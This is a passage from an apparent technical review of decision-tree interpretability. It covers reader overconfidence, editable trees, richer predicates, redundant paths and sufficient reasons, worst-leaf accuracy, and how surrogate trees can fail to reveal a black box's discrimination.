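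People can misread an explanation without realising it, whereas confused readers know they haven't understood. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of misreading in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people in Britain, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, several explanations of a model that predicted disease risk. The model was a decision tree that used three attributes for 99 of them, and a logistic regression that used seven for the others.

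Participants judged two statements about each explanation. One was either true or false according to the explanation, and the other was impossible to judge from it, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, a chart of how important each attribute is overall doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk. Even with the type of explanation that gave the best result on the second statement, only 39% of people recognised that they couldn't tell.

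When participants saw the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". People also made this kind of mistake more often with explanations of the tree than of the regression. Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a model seems easy, people are more likely to read too much into it. The tree was smaller than the regression, but it also had a different form, so the experiment doesn't show that shrinking a tree makes people overconfident.

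A typical mistake was to assume that the attribute at the top of the tree must be the most important one. For the light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is on, either switch can go at the top, and both matter equally. In Trepan Reloaded, an attribute can reach the top partly because it is a general concept. Researchers can make this assumption too. Schaaf and colleagues state as fact that attributes near the top are more important than those near the leaves.

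Removing nodes does little to stop readers from treating the order of the tests as a ranking, because every tree with a predicate has one at the top. A sentence beside the tree saying that the order is not a ranking might help more. Xuan and colleagues similarly recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations to fill the gaps.

### Letting readers edit the tree

In the experiments so far, readers received a finished tree. Chen and colleagues built a program, CoExplain, that lets people change the tree. They reasoned that people remember and understand material better when they have produced some of it themselves.

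CoExplain converts a user's tree into a neural network that gives the same answers:

1. Each predicate becomes a pair of artificial neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no".
2. The next layers combine the answers along each path, so that a neuron is active only if a case meets every condition on the path.
3. The output layer joins all the paths that lead to the same class.

The program can then improve the network by training it on data, and convert the result back into a tree. The user decides whether the training may adjust only the thresholds or also rearrange the predicates. Help choosing thresholds was one of the most common requests in the earlier study. One participant wanted to know the normal range for resting blood pressure.

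To keep the new tree recognisable, the training objective penalises *tree edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one tree into another. Suppose a user's tree has five predicates. A revision that changes only one threshold has a distance of 1, while a completely different tree with three predicates is much farther away. A size-based score would prefer the three-predicate tree, but the user would probably find the revision easier to follow, since four of its five predicates are already familiar.

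Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the program with 43 people. One group could only read the tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could edit it with CoExplain's help. Both kinds of editing improved people's understanding, which the researchers measured by whether people could predict the AI's decisions. Editing with CoExplain took less time and fewer edits than editing by hand.

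People who write a tree can predict what it will do more easily because they already know its rules, which may account for part of the benefit. Other people would need to be tested on the edited trees to find out whether the trees themselves had become clearer. The groups, with about 14 people each, were also too small to reveal much about which readers benefit most.

Editing is useful in fewer cases when the tree is a surrogate for another model. CoExplain changes the underlying network along with the tree, which is possible only if the user controls both. If an engineer edits a surrogate of someone else's aircraft monitor, the monitor stays the same, so any edit that changes the tree's outputs has to be checked against the monitor because it may make the surrogate less faithful.

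### Is size still useful for comparing similar trees?

Most of these objections involve comparing trees that differ in their attributes, form or readers. Someone who defends size as a measure could accept them all and argue that size still works for comparing trees built from the same attributes for the same readers.

Confalonieri and colleagues' experiment supports this. With or without the ontology, people made more mistakes on more complex trees, took longer over them and rated them harder to understand. The ontology's benefit did not depend significantly on the tree's complexity. The experiment is also better evidence than the animal survey that size affects whether people answer correctly, probably because some of its trees had more than 20 internal nodes, while the largest animal tree had only 11 leaves.

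However, "built from the same attributes" can mean two things. If it means that the algorithm could choose from the same list, the reply is too strong. Trepan and Trepan Reloaded started from the same lists, yet people did better with the trees that used general concepts, even after the analysis allowed for size. If it means that the finished trees test the same attributes, the reply is much safer but covers few of the choices that users face. Of Torfah and colleagues' three aircraft diagrams, one tests only time, another tests time and distance, and the third tests time, distance and clouds, so a user choosing among them is choosing which attributes to read about as well as how many nodes to read.

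Trees that test the same attributes can still differ in ways that matter. The two versions of the loan tree are the same size, but in one of them a raise can turn an approval into a rejection. Size is most reliable for deciding whether to remove a part the reader doesn't need, such as a predicate whose branches all lead to the same class. Removing such a predicate changes no predictions and introduces no unfamiliar attributes.

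To choose between a smaller tree and one with clearer attributes, designers need to know how many extra nodes the clearer attributes are worth. An experiment could give the same people pairs of equally faithful trees, one small with obscure attributes and one larger with familiar attributes, and increase the size of the second until its advantage disappeared. Researchers could make a first estimate without recruiting anyone by using the data that Confalonieri and colleagues have published.

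## Is a tree easier to follow if it has fewer but harder predicates?

Simpler predicates, like clearer attributes, are a reason to accept a larger tree. A program can reduce a tree's node count by making each predicate more complex.

The light is on when exactly one of its two switches is on. If each predicate tests one switch, the tree needs three internal nodes, one for the first switch and one for the second switch under each answer. If a predicate can test whether exactly one switch is on, one internal node is enough, but the reader still has to check both switches. Similarly, a tree for the 800-node aircraft monitor could have the single predicate "does the monitor give an alert?" It would have two leaves and perfect fidelity, but it would not explain why the monitor gives an alert.

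In other cases a richer predicate is simpler. Suppose a bank grades income and debt from 1 to 10 and approves a loan if the income grade is higher than the debt grade. On a graph, a diagonal line separates the approved applicants from the rest. A tree that can only compare one grade with a fixed number has to follow this line in steps. No leaf can cover two of the ten combinations with equal grades, because a leaf that included both 3 and 3 and 7 and 7 would also include an income of 7 with a debt of 3, which the bank approves. Likewise, the nine combinations in which income is exactly one grade higher all need separate leaves. The smallest such tree therefore has 19 leaves and 18 predicates. The single predicate "is the income grade higher than the debt grade?" replaces all 18 and is easy to answer.

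But if the bank fits the weights to its data, the predicate might become "is 0.83 × income − 1.16 × debt above −0.4?". The reader then needs a calculator to evaluate it, even though the tree still has one internal node.

### What the reader does at each node

| Predicate | Example | What the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Age over 60? | Compares one value with one number |
| Many-way split | Distance under 0.5 m, 0.5 to 2.5 m, or more? | Finds the range that contains one value |
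| Weighted sum | 0.83 × income − 1.16 × debt above −0.4? | Multiplies each value by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with a number |
| Curve over one attribute | A chart that assigns each age to the left or right branch | Finds one value on the chart and reads off the branch |
| Learned feature | Output of neuron 212 above 0.4? | Runs a neural network, then compares its output with a number |

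The table is ordered roughly from easy to hard, but a simple curve can be easier than a weighted sum. The aircraft tree's time predicate, "between 8 am and noon?", is a simple curve because it sends times in that range down one branch and earlier or later times down the other.

### Weighted sums

A predicate that uses a weighted sum is called *oblique* because its boundary can run at an angle to the axes of a graph. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, note that an oblique tree may have fewer leaves than an ordinary one and still contain more information, since its tests are more complex. *Using Oblique Decision Trees for the Morphological Classification of Galaxies* nevertheless applies Occam's razor to the node count and expects the smaller of two equally accurate trees to do better on new cases. That argument holds only if the nodes are equally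 simple. *CART-ELC* (2025) calls shallower oblique trees "fairly interpretable", citing Murthy and colleagues, but depth doesn't measure how long a reader spends at each level.

Oblique trees are often much shallower than ordinary trees. In *An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019), they were shallower on eight of 12 data sets and deeper on two when both kinds were trained with the same method, TAO. On Spambase the average depth fell from 14.4 to 4.0, while on Wine it rose from 2.8 to 5.0. Whether a drop like the one on Spambase saves the reader any work depends on the number of attributes in each sum. Four predicates with ten attributes each would take 40 multiplications, compared with at most 15 comparisons in the ordinary tree.

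The reader can avoid most of this arithmetic when a predicate sums only two attributes. As *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* points out, a program can draw the boundary on a graph, so the reader can plot the case as a point and see which side it falls on.

### Curves over one attribute

Nakul Upadhya and Eldan Cohen introduced *shape generalised trees* in the same paper. Each internal node has a *shape function*, which divides the values of one attribute into ranges and sends each range left or right. The points where the branch switches are called *change-points*. A threshold test has one change-point, and the test "between 8 am and noon?" has two.

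Upadhya and Cohen argue that these trees are still easy to interpret. A threshold tree may test the same attribute in several places, so the reader has to piece together its overall effect, while a shape function shows the pattern on one chart. The reader consults at most one chart per level. In their eye-tracking example, one condition in a rule is that a title has four or five words, which is no harder to understand than two separate thresholds. On an artificial data set, two shape functions replaced six thresholds and cut the depth from four to two.

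The advantage is less clear when a shape function has many change-points. Upadhya and Cohen consider a pattern that alternates between two classes like a cosine wave, and prove that one shape function can replace any number of thresholds. Over ten full cycles the class changes 20 times, so a threshold tree needs 20 predicates, and the reader of the one-node tree has to find a value among 21 bands. Their training program builds each shape function from a small tree on a single attribute, then assigns that tree's leaves to branches. A count of the outer tree's nodes does not include these inner trees. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that shape functions can be harder to interpret than thresholds.

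Upadhya and Cohen's next program, *Literati*, puts a price on this complexity. It searches for the tree that minimises

errors + Σ (λ + α × number of change-points)

where the sum runs over the internal nodes. If λ and α are each worth five errors, a threshold costs 10, a shape function with three change-points costs 20, and three separate thresholds cost 30. If λ were zero, the shape function and the three thresholds would both cost 15. The user can also cap the number of change-points per node, which the paper justifies as keeping each rule open to human inspection.

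On 24 data sets, *Literati* averaged 90.6% accuracy on new cases, compared with 87.6% for CART and 89.6% for the best program limited to thresholds. Curves probably account for only a small part of the gain over CART. At depth four, accuracy on the training data was 82.7% for CART, 87.3% for *Literati* with thresholds only, and 87.9% with up to three change-points per node. Most of the improvement came from searching more thoroughly. At depths three to six, the curves added 0.4 to 0.6 points.

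The savings in leaves look larger. On the Rice data set, a tree with up to two change-points per node needed 20 leaves to match the training accuracy of a threshold tree with 40. On Avila, it needed 25 instead of 35. But the smaller Rice tree has 19 predicates with up to 38 change-points in total, compared with 39 in the threshold tree. The smaller Avila tree has up to 48, compared with 34. If most of its nodes use both change-points, the Avila tree has fewer leaves but more numbers to read.

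### Features from a neural network

When a convolutional network classifies an image, its early layers detect patterns in small areas and its last layers combine them into a prediction. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán keep the early layers and replace the last ones with an oblique tree that imitates them. The tree is *sparse*, meaning that training pushes many of its weights to zero.

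They tried this on small pictures of ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. The oblique tree had 12 leaves and an error rate of 11.7%, about one percentage point worse than the original network. A CART tree built on the same 400 neuron outputs grew to 5,567 nodes and still made twice as many errors. The oblique tree is far smaller by any count of parts, with 1,298 non-zero parameters compared with at least 2,783 thresholds in the CART tree.

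For a single picture, the comparison favours the CART tree. The oblique tree's first predicate alone adds up 122 neuron outputs. A picture that reaches the "sneaker" leaf passes through four predicates with 445 weights in total, while the CART tree needs at most 31 comparisons. In both trees, the neuron outputs have no names a reader could recognise.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán partly address this by mapping which areas of the picture feed the neurons in each predicate. The predicate that separates bags from sneakers relies mostly on the top left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. The network misclassified one oddly shaped bag without this corner as a shoe. After the researchers drew the corner in, both the network and the tree classified the bag correctly. This is better evidence than a map alone because it tests whether changing the mapped area changes the classification.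 Still, a map shows which areas matter but not what pattern the neurons detect there, and the researchers say that the precise meaning of such a feature is difficult to understand.

### Tests with readers

Neither of Upadhya and Cohen's papers tested shape generalised trees on people, and the earlier one lists such studies as future work. Both cite the animal survey by Piltaver and colleagues as evidence that depth and leaves affect comprehensibility. But that survey asked about simple facts, such as whether an animal has feathers, so its results may not carry over to trees with a chart at every node. Fifty people read the Ms. Pac-Man tree, which used features from a neural network, but they had no ordinary tree to compare it with.

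There is a little more evidence on oblique predicates, which test weighted sums of features. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) mentions a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska that found a preference for trees without them. Huysmans and colleagues' experiment with business students included oblique rules, but not oblique trees.

Friedler and colleagues ran the closest test of whether people can use a weighted sum instead of a staircase of thresholds. They trained trees and logistic regressions on the same four artificial data sets, and both kinds of model classified every test case correctly. Three of the data sets had been rotated, which tilts the boundary between the classes. A threshold tree has to follow a tilted boundary in steps, while a logistic regression needs only one weighted sum. The table shows how the 930 people in the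 analysis did.

| Task | Correct with the tree | Correct with the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the model's output | 77% | 64% |
| Work out the output after a small change to the case | 77% | 62% |
| Both | 64% | 46% |

People apparently made fewer mistakes with a series of comparisons than with a few multiplications, even though the trees were not small. In one published example with only two attributes, a case passes through ten predicates before it reaches a leaf.

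However, the experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty. After adding up the terms, participants also had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^−total) and check whether the result was above 0.5. This calculation was unnecessary because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, and following an oblique tree wouldn't involve it. On the other hand, an oblique tree can require several weighted sums in a row, while these participants calculated only one.

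Complicated conditions don't always slow people down. In the experiments with alien rule sets, people answered faster when a rule spelled out a combination of facts than when it used a name defined elsewhere. Lage and colleagues suggest that the named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan. A condition such as "exactly one switch on" might therefore be easy enough to follow if it is written out in full at the node, but the name of a learned feature refers to a network that nobody can work through by hand.

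### Counting what is inside the predicates

One remedy is to count *terms* instead of nodes. A threshold counts as one term, a weighted sum as one term per attribute, and a shape function as one term per change-point. *Literati*'s objective does this when λ is zero.

| Example | Nodes: thresholds | Nodes: richer predicates | Terms: thresholds | Terms: richer predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two switches | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
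| Income and debt grades | 18 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| Cosine with ten cycles | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Rice | 39 | 19 | 39 | 19 to 38 |
| Avila | 34 | 24 | 34 | 24 to 48 |

Counting terms removes the misleading size reduction in the cosine example and keeps the real one in the loan example. But we still have to decide whether a term in a sum is as easy to follow as a threshold, and Friedler and colleagues' results suggest it isn't. With two attributes, their regression had two terms and their example tree had a path of ten predicates, yet people did better with trees overall. Counting the operations a computer performs may not solve this either. The link between operations and mistakes was clear only for trees, perhaps because the regressions varied less in length.

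Another remedy is to penalize *description length*, the number of bits it takes to write the tree down. The more predicates a program can choose from, the more bits it takes to specify one. Murthy and colleagues show that n cases with d attributes allow n × d thresholds and at most 2^d × C(n, d) oblique predicates, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d cases from n. With 1,000 cases and two attributes, that makes 2,000 thresholds and up to about two million oblique predicates. Specifying a threshold then takes about 11 bits and an oblique predicate about 21, roughly twice as many. With ten attributes, a threshold takes about 13 bits and an oblique predicate about 88, more than six times as many.

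Description length doesn't measure reading effort, though. With a million cases and two attributes, a threshold takes 21 bits instead of 11, although the reader makes the same comparison. "Is income higher than debt?" takes as many bits as the same comparison with awkward weights, unless the designer gives simple weights a shorter code. The number of bits depends even more on the list of available predicates. For the light with ten switches, "an odd number are on" takes 1,024 bits to specify if the list contains every possible condition on the switches, but fewer than four if it contains only that condition and the ten single switches.

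The simplest remedy is to set a fixed list of allowed predicates before comparing tree sizes. A program then can't shrink a tree by inventing harder predicates, and node counts are roughly comparable across trees. The weighted explainability score already uses a fixed list and can give a difficult predicate more weight, but the user has to choose both the list and the weights. Fixing the list also doesn't show whether the Rice tree with 20 leaves and curves is easier to read than the one with 40 leaves and thresholds, because their predicates come from different lists.

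Upadhya and Cohen limit each predicate to two attributes because people can't easily visualise more. That is a sensible start, but people may still misread a predicate they can visualise. A bank could test candidate predicates on its own staff before using them in a tree. It might then allow "is the income grade higher than the debt grade?" and exclude the version with fitted weights, even though both give a tree with one node.

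## Is the path a reader follows the reason for the prediction?

Even when every predicate is easy to answer, a path can mislead the reader about why a tree made its prediction. Here is a small tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A program that searches for optimal sparse trees produced it from the Compas data, and *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* uses it as an example:

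- More than three prior offences?
  - yes: **will reoffend**
  - no: aged over 25?
    - yes: **won't reoffend**
    - no: any juvenile crimes?
      - yes: **will reoffend**
      - no: two or three prior offences?
        - yes: **will reoffend**
        - no: **won't reoffend**

The tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The path includes the answer "no juvenile crimes", but the tree would have made the same prediction if the defendant had committed juvenile crimes. A defendant who reads the path might wrongly conclude that a clean juvenile record had counted against them.

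### Sufficient reasons

A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of a case's attribute values that fixes the tree's prediction whatever the other values are. For the 20-year-old, it consists of age and prior offences. Formally, suppose a tree D assigns class c to a case v. A set S of attributes is sufficient if D(x) = c for every case x that matches v on S. A sufficient set is a sufficient reason if removing any attribute from it would make it insufficient.

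*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy* keeps the ranges from the path instead of the exact values. The reason is then "aged 25 or under, with two or three prior offences", which is more informative than "aged 20, with two prior offences". The table compares each path in the tree with its sufficient reason.

| Path | Prediction | Attributes in the sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than three priors | will reoffend | priors |
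| At most three priors, over 25 | won't reoffend | priors, age |
| At most three priors, 25 or under, juvenile crimes | will reoffend | age, juvenile crimes |
| Two or three priors, 25 or under, no juvenile crimes | will reoffend | priors, age |
| At most one prior, 25 or under, no juvenile crimes | won't reoffend | priors, juvenile crimes |

Three of the five paths include a *redundant* attribute, which doesn't affect the prediction once the others are fixed. Pruning can't solve this, because the predicate on juvenile crimes is redundant for the 20-year-old but decides the outcome for someone of the same age with no prior offences. Explanation size, which counts the distinct attributes on a path, is three for each of these paths, although two attributes are enough to determine the prediction.

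Some readers may notice redundant attributes without help. In Sivaprasad and colleagues' heart disease study, many participants left out the "even if" attributes. Those attributes may have been redundant, and if so, the participants were right about what determined the prediction.

### Can a better tree avoid redundancy?

For some patterns, every tree has paths that include tests the prediction doesn't need. Suppose a machine has n sensors and must stop if any of them detects a fault, so the rule is "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₙ". A tree tests one sensor first. If that sensor detects a fault, the machine stops. Otherwise, the same problem remains with the other n − 1 sensors. This holds whichever sensor comes first, so every tree without superfluous predicates is a chain that tests the sensors one after another.

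When only the last of the n sensors in the chain detects a fault, the path has n predicates, but that sensor's reading alone is enough to stop the machine. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy* uses this example to prove that a path can be longer than a sufficient reason by any factor, even in the smallest possible tree. With ten sensors, nine of the 11 paths include redundant attributes. The exceptions are the path that stops at the first sensor and the path where no sensor detects a fault, which needs all ten readings.

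The smallest tree for the light with ten switches has 1,023 predicates, but none of its paths contains a redundant condition, because flipping any one switch changes the output. The sensor tree scores far better on node count, although most of its paths contain redundant conditions.

Redundancy can also appear in very small trees. Suppose a tree has two classes and two yes-or-no predicates, A and B, on different attributes. One answer to A leads to a leaf of class c, and the other leads to B. One of B's leaves must also have class c, or B would serve no purpose. A case that reaches this leaf would get class c whatever the answer to A, so A is redundant on that path.

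### How common is it?

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy* reports tests of two training programs on 67 public data sets. One of them, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths in these trees were redundant. The figure was 46.9% for ITI, an older program that tended to grow deeper trees.

The share of redundant paths varied widely between data sets. With Interpretable AI, 86% of the paths for Car Evaluation were redundant, but none of the 61 paths in a tree that recognised handwritten digits were. The number of classes probably explains part of this, because changing an answer on the path is less likely to lead back to the same class when there are ten digits to choose from.

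On average, the redundant paths covered 20.1% of the possible combinations of attribute values for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI. These figures count every combination equally, including ones that never occur, so the share of real people who would receive a redundant explanation could be higher or lower.

Optimal sparse trees had the same problem. In published examples for four data sets, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. The longest path in the tic-tac-toe tree tests five squares and predicts a win for X, but X's marks in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to guarantee that prediction. The paper also lists 24 trees from textbooks and articles, all of which have at least one redundant path.

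The largest differences came from very deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid disease had 40 predicates, while its sufficient reasons had five or six attributes. Part of this difference is probably because ITI's trees often test the same attribute several times.

The paper concludes that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. The experiments support this only under that definition, since they measured the length of explanations and not whether people understood them. A path is also easier to check than a sufficient reason, because a reader only has to follow it. To check that age and prior offences settle the 20-year-old's case, a reader has to make sure that neither "won't reoffend" leaf is still reachable.

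### Removing the redundant attributes

A program can do this checking instead. It takes one attribute on the path at a time, lets it have any value, and looks for a leaf of another class that has become reachable. For the 20-year-old, it might proceed as follows:

1. Let juvenile crimes take any value. Both answers lead to "will reoffend", so leave this attribute out.
2. Let age take any value as well. Someone over 25 with two prior offences gets "won't reoffend", so put age back.
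3. Let the number of prior offences take any value. Someone aged 20 with no prior offences and no juvenile crimes gets "won't reoffend", so put prior offences back.

The program goes through the tree once per attribute, so the time for one path is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of attributes. Removing the redundancy took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI's trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI's. Interpretable AI had needed an average of 70 seconds to train each tree.

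This method always finds a sufficient reason, but not necessarily the shortest one, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tries the attributes. Finding the shortest is NP-hard. A path can also have many sufficient reasons. In a tree for an insurance data set, one path with ten predicates had 39. The user could then choose among them by preference. For example, a banker might choose one that doesn't mention an applicant's age.

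### Reasons that are only probably sufficient

Some sufficient reasons are still too long to be useful. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, shorten them by accepting a small chance that the prediction changes. They require only that

P(D(x) = c, given that x matches the case on S) ≥ δ

where the user chooses δ. With δ = 1, the set has to be fully sufficient. In their example, a full explanation needs two of three attributes. One of these is enough by itself in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of the other two attributes, a probability of about 0.94. If δ is 0.93, the program can therefore leave the second attribute out.

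The probability is easy to compute for a tree. For each leaf, the program multiplies the number of values each attribute can still take to get the number of combinations that reach the leaf. It then divides the total for leaves of class c by the total for all leaves.

Finding a minimal set is harder than before, because adding an attribute to the set can lower the probability. Suppose a tree approves three of the four combinations of two yes-or-no answers and denies only "yes, no". For an applicant who answered "yes, yes", the probability of approval is 75% if neither answer is fixed, 50% if only the first is, and 100% if both are. A program that removes one attribute at a time might stop too early. Izza and colleagues found that their fast method, which works this way, still returned a minimal set in most cases.

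A bigger problem is that they treat the attributes as independent and all their values as equally likely. In the reoffending tree, the number of prior offences ranges from 0 to 38. Under these assumptions, a random defendant aged 20 has a 37 in 39 chance of having at least two. The tree predicts reoffending for all of these defendants, and also for those with fewer prior offences and a juvenile crime. "Aged 20" is therefore a sufficient reason with a probability of 38/39, or about 97%. But far more defendants have one prior offence than have 30, so this explanation greatly overstates how far age alone determines the prediction. Estimating the probability from real defendants would avoid the problem, though the result would depend on the sample.

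### Short reasons without short paths

Limiting a tree's depth to k guarantees that every prediction has a sufficient reason with at most k attributes. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel ask in *Interpretable DNFs* whether other models can give the same guarantee. They consider yes-or-no attributes and two classes, and require a short reason for every decision, positive or negative.

The doctor who refers patients with at least two of three symptoms has such a policy. Any two symptoms are a sufficient reason to refer, and the absence of any two is a sufficient reason not to. But a tree for this policy must have depth three, because the doctor must still ask about the third symptom when a patient has only one of the first two. More generally, a majority vote among 2k − 1 people has reasons of size k but needs a tree of depth 2k − 1.

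The gap between the length of the path and the size of the reason can be even wider. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one of three rules, and each rule has three conditions that appear in no other rule. Three facts are enough to explain any decision, because meeting all three conditions of one rule guarantees approval, and failing one condition of each rule guarantees denial. But a tree may have to test all nine conditions before it can decide.

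Short reasons also limit how complex a model can be. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a reason with at most k attributes, then kᵏ if-then rules are enough to describe each class, however many attributes the data contain. With k = 3, that is 27 rules per class.

Their alternative to trees is the *nested k-DNF*, a restricted kind of disjunctive normal form (rules joined by "or"). To build one, the designer arranges conditions in a grid with k rows and k columns. Each rule takes some conditions from the left end of one or more rows, up to k in total. With k = 2, a bank's grid might be:

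| | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | permanent job | high income |
| Row 2 | owns a home | no debts |

The bank could then approve applicants who have a permanent job and a high income, a permanent job and a home, or a home and no debts. It could not use a rule requiring only a high income and no debts, because a rule that uses a row's second condition must also use its first.

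This restriction keeps the reasons for denial short. A reason for denial is a set of unmet conditions that rules out every approval rule. The set never needs two conditions from the same row, because every rule that contains the condition on the right also contains the one on the left, so it needs at most k conditions. For example, "no permanent job and no home" rules out all three approval rules. A tree of depth two could not represent this policy, because it can test at most three attributes and the policy depends on four.

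Cooper and colleagues found nested k-DNFs competitive with decision trees on various data sets. Nested k-DNFs don't replace trees entirely, because they cannot represent the majority vote for every k. They also give the reader no path to follow, so they suit a person who receives a finished explanation better than staff who have to work out each decision themselves.

### Is the rule at a leaf true?

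A sufficient reason explains the tree's prediction but may explain little about the actual outcome. In the tic-tac-toe tree, X's marks in two corners are enough to fix the prediction, even though they don't win the game. The tree is right 83% of the time overall, but that figure doesn't show how often this rule is right.

Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, argue that people will read each leaf as a rule, so each leaf should be accurate. They measure a tree by the accuracy of its worst leaf:

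A(T) = the smallest, over all leaves ℓ, of (correctly classified cases in ℓ) / (all cases in ℓ)

Overall accuracy is an average of the leaf accuracies, weighted by the number of cases in each leaf, so a small bad leaf hardly affects it. Suppose two trees each have four leaves and classify 1,000 cases:

| Leaf | Cases | Accuracy, first tree | Accuracy, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 94% | 90% |
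| 2 | 300 | 94% | 90% |
| 3 | 300 | 94% | 90% |
| 4 | 100 | 54% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The trees have the same size and overall accuracy, but the fourth rule of the first tree is barely better than a coin toss. Someone whose case ends there receives an explanation that looks just as definite as the others. Nemecek and colleagues found a real example in the pol data set, where two trees had similar overall accuracy on new cases, but the worst leaf was right 57.1% of the time in one and 86.5% in the other.

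To find trees whose least accurate leaf is more accurate, they use *mixed-integer optimisation*, in which a solver searches for the variable values that give the best result under a set of constraints. Some variables record which attribute and threshold each node uses, and others record which leaf each training case reaches. Another variable, Q, cannot exceed the accuracy of any leaf, and the solver maximises Q. Every leaf must receive at least 50 training cases, and the tree's depth is at most four. Afterwards, the program merges neighbouring leaves that predict the same class.

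Without such safeguards, the objective would favour trees that are too small, such as a single "low risk" leaf when few patients are at high risk. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the solver without a starting tree, it produced very small trees, so they started it from a tree built by CART.

They compared the method with CART on 23 data sets, using ten random splits of each. Its worst leaf was on average 7.09 percentage points more accurate than CART's. The largest gain was on home equity loans, where worst-leaf accuracy rose from 48.8% to 67.2%, but accuracy in the worst leaf fell slightly on a few data sets. The solver usually could not prove within eight hours per split that it had found the best tree.

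These figures probably make both methods look worse than they are, because a small leaf receives few test cases. In the Compas data, a leaf with 50 training cases would receive about 12 test cases. If its rule were really right 60% of the time, it would still score below half about one time in six, and the measure is the lowest score in the tree. CART's average of 45.0% on Compas therefore doesn't mean that its worst rule was usually wrong. Chance also affects the new method's average there, which was 57.1%.

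The improvement came with lower overall accuracy on Compas, where the new trees were right less than 65% of the time and CART's almost 67%. To recover the lost accuracy, Nemecek and colleagues attached a separate XGBoost model to each leaf. Averaged over all the data sets, the combined models were only about one percentage point less accurate than XGBoost alone. But the tree's decision matched the combined model's in just 62.3% of cases, so the tree was a wrong explanation for more than a third of the decisions.

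Even an accurate tree can have a leaf that is too unreliable to serve as a rule. One rule in a Compas tree from the new method predicts that defendants under 23 with at most three prior offences will reoffend. On new cases, 40% of the people it describes did not reoffend. Printing each leaf's accuracy on new cases, and the number of those cases, beside its prediction would warn the reader without changing the tree.

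### What a surrogate tree can hide

Readers use a surrogate tree to learn about a black box, so a sufficient reason is less conclusive because it guarantees only the tree's prediction. In the aircraft tree, a starting distance of 2.5 metres or more is sufficient for an alert. But the tree agreed with the monitor on 90% of cases, so the monitor may give no alert for some planes that start 3 metres away.

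High fidelity also permits complete failure on a small group. If a surrogate has 90% fidelity, it could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 10% of the cases. Suppose a bank's black box refuses everyone in a minority group and decides all other applications by income. There are 1,000 applicants, 80 of them in the minority, and 30% of each group have a high income. A surrogate tree that tests only income gives these results:

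| | Black box | Surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants approved | 276 of 920 | 276 of 920 |
| Minority applicants approved | 0 of 80 | 24 of 80 |

The surrogate disagrees with the black box on only 24 applicants, so its fidelity is 97.6%. Checking each leaf separately wouldn't reveal much either, since the "approve" leaf agrees with the black box on 276 of its 300 cases, or 92%. But the surrogate is wrong about every minority applicant with a high income, and a reader would conclude that the bank considers only income.

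Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, studied whether a surrogate tree would expose discrimination of this kind. They imagined a world of elves and ogres in which a bank's black box never gives an ogre a loan. They proved that the species predicate, which they had expected to find at or near the top of a surrogate tree, can end up at the lowest level, because its position depends on the sample of cases as well as on what the black box does. Readers who take the top predicate to be the most important would then underestimate the role of species. If a regulator limits the depth to keep the tree readable, the predicate may disappear.

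The proofs cover simple black boxes with mostly independent attributes, so they don't show how often this happens with real lending models. Even so, they show that a missing or low-placed predicate is not evidence of fair treatment. A size limit makes the problem worse because it can remove the predicate a regulator is looking for.

Sufficient reasons can help to expose the species predicate if it is still in the tree. Suppose the tree tests salary first and refuses an ogre with a low salary at that point. The path mentions only salary, but "ogre" is also a sufficient reason for the refusal, because the tree refuses ogres at every salary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy* distinguishes reasons restricted to the attributes on the path from reasons that may use any attribute. A program that lists the second kind would report that species alone is enough for the refusal, but it could not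 do so if a depth limit had already removed the species predicate.

Wilhelm and Zweig point out that comparing approval rates for elves and ogres easily exposes a bank that refuses every ogre. Discrimination is harder to detect if the bank treats ogres worse only when they have a medium salary, because the approval rates are closer together and the bank may be able to attribute the difference to something else. A regulator with access to the black box could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in species and see whether the decisions match. This test requires no tree, but it would miss discrimination through other attributes linked to species, such as an applicant's address.
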